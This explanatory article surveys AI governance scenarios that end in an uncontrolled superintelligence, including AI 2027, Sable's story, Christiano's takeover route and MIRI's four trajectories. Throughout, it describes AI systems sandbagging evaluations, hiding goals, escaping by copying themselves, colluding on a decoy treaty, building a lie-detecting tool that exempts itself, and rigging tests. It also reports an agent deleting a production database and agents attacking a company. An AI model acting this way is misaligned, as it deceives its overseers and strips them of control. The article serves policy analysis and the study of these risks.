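# Uncontrolled Superintelligence as an Ending in AI Governance Scenarios

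## Scenario analysis, superintelligence and loss of control: the basic concepts

Uncontrolled superintelligence is a recurring ending in written scenarios about the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In this ending, an AI system far more capable than any human permanently escapes human control. Governments, research institutes and independent groups write governance scenarios to compare policies. They suppose that a state races, bans, waits or negotiates, and trace the consequences. Unlike most bad endings, this one leaves nobody able to try something else. This raises the question of how the possibility of a permanent ending should affect decisions that governments make now, before anyone knows how likely it is.

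### Scenarios and forecasts

Scenario analysis means working through one or more detailed possible futures to test assumptions and policies. *Looking back on looking forward*, a European Environment Agency review of research on the method, defines a scenario as "a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality". Forecasters estimate what will happen, when, or how likely it is, while scenario writers describe what might happen and can leave the probability open.

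Forecasting and scenario analysis also treat change differently. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the way the system works is fixed, so they become less reliable as the world changes. Scenario writers let the system change. In the toolkit's basic method, a group picks two important uncertainties, draws each as a line between two extremes, crosses the lines to get four possible worlds, and describes life in each. Officials can then test a proposed policy against all four to see where it would fail.

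*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) used a larger version of this method. The report grew out of a workshop in Ottawa, where a Canadian think tank and the Privy Council Office brought together about thirty security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five possible speeds of AI progress with two levels of human control and three sizes of the leading group of developers, which gave 30 combinations. They kept five, including "Rogue ASI", their name for uncontrolled superintelligence. Because they deliberately favoured extreme and neglected cases, its inclusion among the five does not mean it has a one-in-five chance of happening.

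Military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. RAND, an American research institute, published the study; language models drafted most of its prose and the researchers checked it. A forecast alone gives a planner little to act on, because someone who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular measure would raise or lower that chance.

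One weakness of scenarios is that detail makes a story convincing without making it likely. GO-Science warns against scenarios that are too utopian or too dystopian, because most futures will mix the appealing with the disturbing. A scenario that ends in uncontrolled superintelligence clearly goes against this guidance. That is some reason to be suspicious of it, though a rule about most futures cannot exclude an extreme one.

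Other analysts reach the same ending using tabletop exercises or formal models. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AIs and decide what each does next, so the ending depends on the players' choices rather than on a single author. In a formal model, the analyst specifies each side's options and payoffs and derives what a self-interested side would do. One such model is the assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect otherwise.

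### Superintelligence, misalignment and the intelligence explosion

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that roughly matches skilled humans at most such tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, and neither implies that it is conscious.

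An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. Developers first build a system that can do the work of an AI researcher, then run many copies of it at once, day and night, at faster than human speed. The copies design a better system, which then takes over the research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the period of human-level AI to be so brief under these conditions that they gave it no scenario of its own. Sarma and colleagues caution that automating research may only be what the field needs to keep up its present pace, in which case more automation would bring no explosion. The disagreement matters for control because governments would have time to notice trouble if AI improved slowly, but might not if it improved quickly.

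Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI acts on and those its developers intended. It can arise without malice because developers train today's systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their rules, and they cannot yet interpret most of what happens inside them. A misaligned chatbot is a nuisance, but a misaligned ASI would be dangerous, according to the usual argument, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being shut down. A capable system therefore has reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, whatever its goal.

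Cass-Beggs and da Mota think developers are highly unlikely to be able to control an ASI if it arrives soon, and they see only a very small chance that it would come to respect human interests unprompted. They cite deception that researchers have observed in current models and the lack of proven control methods. They also list candidate methods, such as using weaker but trustworthy AI systems to check stronger ones. The rogue ending depends on the judgement that these methods will fail or come too late, so someone who expects them to work will predict a different ending to the same intelligence explosion.

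### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It may be temporary or permanent, and official definitions differ on this point. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not specify how long the loss must last. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control".

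Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to clear this up in the *Loss of Control Playbook* of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They graded events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They arrived at three degrees:

- **Deviation** is limited harm that people can easily stop. A coding agent, for instance, wiped an entire production database although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing.
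- **Bounded loss of control** is great harm that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, people eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximal harm that nobody can ever contain. The main example is human extinction, as in one of the two endings of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

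Strict loss of control is the degree that scenario writers treat as terminal. A terminal outcome is an ending from which a scenario allows no recovery, even through later policy.

The evidence behind the three degrees is thinner than the neat scheme suggests. Stix and colleagues read 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight of the twelve were bounded and four, all of them extinctions, were strict. None was a deviation, and on that ground the authors would keep the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that American security agencies adopted in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. Because the damages differ so widely, they put them on a logarithmic scale:

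score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The border then scores about 62, the cheapest of the twelve scenarios (about $30 billion) scores 71, and the costliest ($550 trillion) scores 100.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence because they lacked separate data. Their graph therefore cannot show that any event is permanent, although extinction is permanent by definition. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented, since its cost is unusually easy to calculate. The four extinction cases among the twelve reflect what writers describe concretely and are not evidence of how likely extinction is. Stix and colleagues' judgement that no real event had matched the scale of these scenarios dates from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

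### What makes an outcome terminal

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's rogue scenario describes how the chance of recovery disappears. The ASI needs people at first because it cannot do physical work itself, so it pays, threatens or persuades them to act for it. It feigns loyalty by handing over useful inventions while sabotaging rival ASI projects. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people, and it removes humanity as an obstacle.

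The authors place the point of no return well before that last step, at the moment when the system can outthink humanity, after which it is "most likely too late to stop it". Until then, people might still destroy the system's data centre or shut down large parts of the internet, and the authors want governments to plan for both. They regard prevention as far safer, since a new ASI might hide or talk people out of acting. Stix and colleagues also warn that nobody may be able to tell when control was lost, because the damage can follow much later.

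A terminal outcome also allows no second attempt. Societies have mostly learned to manage dangerous technology from its failures. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the fault and engineers change the design. After extinction, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy carries a one percent chance of disaster each year. A government can survive a recoverable disaster and then change the policy, but if the disaster is terminal, the chance of surviving fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent.

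The losses also fall on every party, including the one that built the system. With most weapons, the side that gets them first gains something, but a state or company that wins a race to an uncontrollable ASI suffers the same losses as those it beat. Stix and colleagues infer that every nation has a selfish interest in stopping the others from causing such an outcome, since events in one country could affect all of them. A government will act on that interest only if it believes the danger is real.

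Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would oblige governments to prepare. They separate "no regrets" measures, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. An example of a necessary bet is the ability to block the creation of ASI anywhere in the world. The conventional course is to carry out the no regrets measures and keep the necessary bets ready. Cass-Beggs and da Mota would start on both, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Sarma and colleagues reason similarly about preparation, though they endorse no particular scenario.

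This argument is right that a permanent loss justifies more effort at prevention than a recoverable loss of the same size, and action on weaker evidence. It does not show that a given measure works or does more good than harm. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" without estimating them, and a long halt to advanced AI would also delay the medical and scientific gains that they expect from it. A measure against one ending can make another more likely. For example, merging all AI projects under one government might end a race, but it would give that government extraordinary power.

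### Three neighbouring endings

In a human dictatorship through AI, the ASI obeys a small group of people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a faction in a company or government that uses its ASI to cripple rivals and impose its values on later generations. Like loss of control to an ASI, this could be permanent, but some humans stay in control and get what they wanted, so an ambitious faction has a motive to bring it about. Better alignment would not prevent this, because a dictator needs an obedient ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota look to checks and balances for protection, perhaps international ones.

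Great-power war can follow when rival states each have a controllable ASI, or are close to having one, and one of them miscalculates. Even if such a war were the worst in history, it might leave survivors with governments, who could rebuild and choose differently. Stix and colleagues therefore place most wars that an AI sets off under bounded loss of control.

Gradual disempowerment, the slow displacement of humans from decisions, requires neither a superintelligence nor an escape. Firms and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until people no longer matter much to the economy or to politics. This can happen even if each system does just what its user asks. Countries have time to reverse course, at least early on, but one that does so alone falls behind, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose joint limits on adoption. Stix and colleagues left this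 ending out of their scale because they considered it too uncertain.

### Verification and the nuclear comparison

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure these states' declared nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect any diversion of the material early enough for other governments to respond.

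Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI systems. Treaty designers focus on it for the same reason that nuclear inspectors focus on enriched uranium and plutonium. A large stock of a scarce physical input is harder to copy or hide than knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the chips that could train a forbidden system also run ordinary commercial services, while highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses.

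A covert project is AI development that a party hides from the other parties to an agreement. Iraq provides a nuclear precedent. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared sites while it pursued a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency later drew up an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

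Breakout time is the time a party would need, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to build the forbidden system. Nuclear analysts usually measure it as the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran sought to extend it from a few months to at least a year, so that others could react. A government that notices a nuclear breakout too late can still try to deter the newly armed state. It would not have that option against an ASI that has already escaped, so it must detect the breakout while the system is still being built.

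## Written scenarios that end in an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a permanent loss of control in which AI systems with goals of their own gain the power that people and governments now hold. The best-known account is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, a month-by-month story that begins in mid-2025 and runs past 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a member of the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced the story. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including the US Vice President.

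*AI 2027* was written forwards, one period at a time, until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending, and the one they reached was human extinction. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same starting point. *AI 2027* explains in a note that this was harder, because they had to steer towards a good outcome from a difficult situation. Writing the extinction ending first shows that it seemed the more natural course to them, though they were already worried about AI when they began.

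### From automated research to a misaligned system

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains its models to be good at AI research above all else, hoping that faster research will keep it ahead of its American competitors and of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

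In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Agent-2 raises that factor to 3 in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The factor only reaches 4, because research also needs experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. It rises to 10 by June. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 raise it to about 50, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

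The misalignment comes from how OpenBrain trains these models. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. When answers are hard to check, the graders cannot tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest, so they reward both. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures, but it isn't plotting anything. Agent-4 has a mix of drives, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else, and it is willing to scheme against the company.

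The story in AI 2027 depends heavily on the assumption that, from Agent-3 onwards, the models reason in long lists of numbers rather than English. These lists, which it calls "neuralese", could carry over a thousand times as much information as text, but humans can't read them. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". When it was written, its authors knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models.

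### The evidence and the vote

In September 2027, OpenBrain finds three warning signs while using Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity, show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team's existing methods also fail to reliably correct or catch models that the team deliberately built to be misaligned.

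Each finding has an innocent explanation. Probes raise false alarms, and the experiments with deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain would miss a scheming AI if it had one. Some staff also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm inside a secure, monitored data centre.

The safety team makes its case in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4 until they know more. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full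 speed, with more safety training and closer monitoring of Agent-4.

The story branches at this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members switching sides would turn one result into the other. The committee has the same evidence in both versions, and neither Congress nor any foreign government has a vote.

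The committee's vote determines what it later learns. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. The alignment team questions isolated copies about their research, and they contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The team discovers that Agent-4 has been hiding its work on how AI systems function internally so that it can align its successor to itself. This finally persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. In the race ending, nobody runs that investigation, and Agent-4's successor keeps such evidence from the committee. A member who votes to continue until there is proof will therefore never get it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had this danger in mind when they warned governments against waiting for certainty.

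### The two endings

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China's leader, now afraid of misalignment as well as defeat, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President declines because America is winning. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, though nobody in the scenario notices. Over the next two years, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty. People grow more confident with each quiet week, although a patient misaligned system would behave the same way. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone to free up land for factories.

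In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but researchers can read its plans and learn how its training went wrong. It is also much weaker, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President merges the country's main AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence, Safer-4, that obeys it.

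In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, humans keep control of the AI, but that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty people who command Safer-4. Some of them have fantasised about taking over the world. For this reason, 80,000 Hours describes the scenario's two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. AI 2027 favours slowing down over racing, but does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

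The slowdown ending also has a weak point. It is not obvious why Agent-4 would let the committee cut its memory, because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and AI 2027 says it could more than likely break into the servers that house it. Agent-4 might be very good at research but bad at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. If neither explanation is plausible, the October vote comes too late, and the decision that matters is the earlier one to put Agent-4 in charge of its own security.

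The two-month gap also matters. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by one month. It uses this smaller gap because several companies looked close to the lead at the start of 2026. A company that paused alone there would soon fall behind a domestic competitor, whatever China did.

### The settlement between the United States and China

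Both endings include a treaty that the AIs negotiate. In the race ending, a Chinese system called DeepCent-2 recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same given the chance. Despite their different goals, the two agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons. An arms race follows, and in 2029 the AIs propose to end it by having both governments replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, that would want America and China to flourish. The AIs design the successor and the chips it runs on, and international monitors watch both countries make the switch.

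The monitors work and both countries comply, but the monitors can confirm only that each country is running the agreed model, not that the model is safe. Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two misaligned systems and no longer has a rival.

In the slowdown ending, only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. American diplomats warn Beijing and offer a set of tests that China can run itself. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, in data centres whose security DeepCent-2 may effectively control, and the results show no problem. DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4, the American system, a deal to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a "decoy" treaty for the public, and its enforcement mechanism also enforces their private bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while Beijing hears only about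 the decoy. Around 2030, a coup planned by the AIs removes the Chinese government.

A test is informative only if a dangerous system is less likely to pass it than a safe one. Let *m* be the probability, before the test, that a model is misaligned. If every aligned model passes, and a misaligned model passes with probability *p*, then

P(misaligned | passes) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *m*)

Suppose that *m*, the probability of misalignment before testing, is one half. If an independent test catches nine out of ten misaligned models, a misaligned model passes with probability *p* = 0.1, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 9 percent. If a misaligned model designed the test, it will have made sure that it passes, so *p* = 1 and the probability of misalignment stays at one half, however elaborate the test is. Trying the test out beforehand does not help much. In the race ending,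 Agent-5 builds a tool for reading AI thoughts that is accurate in every trial and gives false reports only when used on Agent-5.

Such checks fail to protect even the government that trusts them most, because its own AI wrote them. Useful checks would have to come from people, or from AI systems with no stake in the result, and probably before any AI can outwit its inspectors. Both versions of the story include an opportunity to set up such checks. In the race ending, the opportunity is China's offer in November 2027. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a deal a month later, when work on the technical means of enforcing one is already under way. They drop it because neither country wants to seem to give in, and neither trusts the enforcement mechanisms enough.

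The scenario also assumes that two AIs with different goals could reach a bargain and bind themselves to it. If they couldn't, each would have a reason to expose the other to its human overseers.

### Three other routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Galvanic, a fictional company, trains an AI named Sable that reasons in a form the company cannot read. Sable realises that its makers would change its goals if they understood them, so it hides those goals. It escapes by copying itself onto other computers, acquires money and recruits human helpers, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the world short of workers and dependent on AI for treatment. Governments hand over more and more computing power, Sable becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out. Sable escapes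 while it is still fairly weak, before anything like the Oversight Committee could meet, so a government that relied on such a committee would act too late.

Soares believes that this kind of misalignment is already visible on a small scale. He told Persuasion about users whose AI altered the tests instead of solving the problem as they had asked. It admitted the mistake, then did it again and hid what it had done. An AI that cheats on a programming test is still far from one that would kill for its goals, and the story depends on AI systems developing from the first into the second.

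Paul Christiano's route to a takeover also starts with models cheating in training. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto in November 2026, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. In his account, training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers punish cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. The surest way to get a high score is then to seize control of the grading.

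El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes the later steps in Christiano's account, after the people who would correct the grading have become an obstacle. The AI takes over the company that runs it, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and each gain makes the next one easier. Christiano thinks OpenAI's agents took the early steps when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though without treating humans as obstacles or trying to take over completely. He calls the remaining risk exceptionally high.

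Switching the systems off would be hard. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that many people would have to agree to a shutdown while the AIs worked to divide them. Any country or company that gave up its AI would also fall behind those that kept theirs.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that many people will not accept the step from a captured grading system to an irreversible disaster. He notes that an AI might collect its reward and want nothing more, that it might judge a takeover too risky, or that people might notice in time. Christiano's case requires that an AI with a perfect score still fears humans will take the score away. That is plausible for a system that cares about its future scores, but much less so for one that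 cares only about its current task. Mowshowitz also remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world a decade ago. Christiano had already given a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), so the general argument predates the recent incidents, although they provide new evidence for some of its steps.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why people could lose their influence even if no AI schemed. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in the others. For example,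 a company that no longer needs workers can lobby for laws that favour machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of a similar route, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces workers, who eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. Safety tests on a single model would not reveal a problem, so most of the remedies involve how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their income.

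*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could cut the demand that pays for AI or bring a government hostile to AI to power. Such a government could do little alone, though, and Kulveit and colleagues, like Cass-Beggs and da Mota, call for countries to act together.

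| Step | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable's story | Christiano's route | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research first | Yes | No | Probably | Not needed |
| An AI hides goals that its makers did not intend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| The AI leaves its makers' control early | No, they trust it with more power | Yes, it escapes | Yes, it captures the company | No escape |
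| People help the AI gain power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through ordinary business and politics |
| The AI kills people deliberately | Yes | Yes | Possible | No |
| People can no longer reverse the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all four routes to takeover, people hand over power, usually because the AI is useful or because a rival is using it. Only three of the routes depend on misalignment, so a perfect solution to alignment would block those three but leave gradual disempowerment possible.

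### What a detailed story can prove

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave a higher average probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

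Each added detail makes a scenario like *AI 2027* less likely, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a takeover requires five steps: AI automates research quickly, the resulting system schemes against its makers, nobody finds conclusive evidence, leaders press on, and the AI succeeds. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, all five together have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the story also specifies that a committee makes the decision and that the AIs broker a treaty, and each detail has a 50 percent chance, the probability of the full story drops to about 8 percent.

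An AI takeover is more likely than the exact story in AI 2027, because the AI could also win without the committee or the treaty, or by another route. Showing that the full story is improbable therefore reveals little about how likely the ending is, as does finding the story convincing. The details that matter are the ones the ending depends on. The committee's 6–4 vote could have been 7–3, but AI 2027 expects events to go differently if AIs keep thinking in readable English.

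Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story of Sable, a fictional AI, as an illustration and argue that the ending is easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Their argument therefore doesn't need a long chain of details to be right, but it depends entirely on the premise that AI will be far more capable than humanity and have conflicting goals. The chess example assumes both conditions, but people disagree about whether they will be true of AI.

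The dates in *AI 2027* have attracted the most detailed criticism. The authors based them partly on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete. The horizon for coding tasks had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. In one version of their model, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then even infinitely many doublings take only

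*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or at a second. The curve therefore gives an early date almost regardless of how capable present systems are, and titotal found little evidence for choosing it. He also pointed out that a graph the authors had publicised did not come from their model.

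Eli Lifland replied for the authors. He acknowledged several of the errors but defended the accelerating curve. People can work on projects of any length, so an AI that fully matches them has no finite horizon, and steady doubling would never reach that point. This is a reason to expect the trend to speed up eventually, but it doesn't justify the 10 percent figure or an early start. In July 2025 the authors made their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, and in December they corrected the graph. They have also stressed that when they published, 2027 was only the most likely year. Lifland's median for the same milestone was 2030.

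In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that quantitative progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he saw a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He also thought the acceleration that titotal had questioned seemed to be happening, though the standard test of time horizons had become too easy for AI systems and could no longer settle the question.

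The graded predictions, which cover 2025, were the easiest to make. AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. A good score for 2025 cannot show that a later system will scheme or that a committee will misjudge it. If progress is slower than forecast, the same events could still follow, but governments would have more time to act before the committee votes.

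### Scenario scrutiny

The same group believes stories are useful for testing policies even if they never come true. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which that proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company is doing what serves it best given what the others do. This method tests a single plan, whereas scenario planners use several futures to prepare for different contingencies.

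The group gives the example of laws that make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In October 2027 of the group's story, OpenBrain must choose between running a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and letting DeepCent take the lead. A liability law may have prevented some careless product releases before then, but it does not help with this choice. A plan to beat China to AGI has a different gap, because it does not cover whether the American government, if America wins with a year to spare, should sabotage the Chinese project, share the technology or simply enjoy the growth.

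Writing scenarios also changed the group's own policy. While drafting one in which America and China agree to pause, the writers realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, so they added earlier in the story a crash programme to develop it. Their policy scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in 2026 and follows a single proposal, a verified deal between America and China to slow AI development.

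The AI Futures Project treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum standard, like the blueprint a builder must submit to bid for a contract. The group also admits that scenarios take a long time to read, draw debate towards minor details and can make their writers overconfident. An event described at length is easier to imagine and so feels more likely, which is the conjunction problem again. The group therefore wants policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

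Another difficulty is that the person proposing a policy usually writes the scenario used to test it. Someone who fears misaligned AI will write a future in which liability laws achieve little, while someone who fears criminals using AI will write one in which the courts survive and the laws work. The AI Futures Project accepts this and hopes the two writers will argue openly about which future is more plausible. It also recommends outside reviewers and finds tabletop exercises useful because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role.

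## Comparisons of government strategies and the endings they lead to

A strategy comparison describes several courses that governments could take and the disasters each one risks, which shows the trade-offs between them. *AI 2027* mostly follows a race, so a reader who accepts the story still cannot tell whether sabotage or a worldwide ban would have ended better.

### MIRI's four trajectories

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky and Soares belong to. It describes four trajectories, which differ in how governments respond to advanced AI, and rates each for four dangers. The first is loss of control, which the team expects to end in extinction. Misuse covers catastrophes that people cause with AI, through malice or carelessness. War means a conflict over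 AI between great powers. Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt with an off switch | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

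Under light-touch regulation, governments leave the main decisions to AI companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes this as roughly the situation in April 2026. This approach can lead to loss of control because companies compete to build more capable systems, nobody knows how to steer a superintelligence, and no authority makes them wait. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to use, which helps terrorists and increases the number of groups that can do advanced research. All of those groups would have to cooperate in any later pause. Supporters of a light touch hope that defensive technology will keep up, but the team replies that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. The team also doubts that the arrangement can last, since governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

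In a US national project, the US government takes charge of AI development, guards the secrets and tries to reach superintelligence before any other country. The idea comes from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Central control keeps the technology away from terrorists, which is why the strategy has a low rating for misuse. But the project has to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid a war, build the system, align it, turn a technical lead into power over other countries, and stop its own leaders from abusing that power. Failure at any of these could be disastrous.

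The race makes loss of control likely in a national project, because the government has to build a superintelligence before its rivals do, whether or not anyone knows how to control one. The government would also struggle to judge how much of its lead it could use for safety work, since AI systems may deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. MIRI argues that even an American victory would not last, because power would pass to the AI systems.

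Threats of sabotage might keep AI development slow without a treaty. Each country warns that it will disrupt any rival project that becomes too advanced, by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by destroying data centres. This works only if states can monitor and sabotage one another's projects. Security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival government to get in. Humans could lose control of AI if a state hides its project or others notice it too late. States might also tolerate a powerful system that a rival built for commercial reasons, because it seemed to pose no military threat, and find out too late that nobody could control it.

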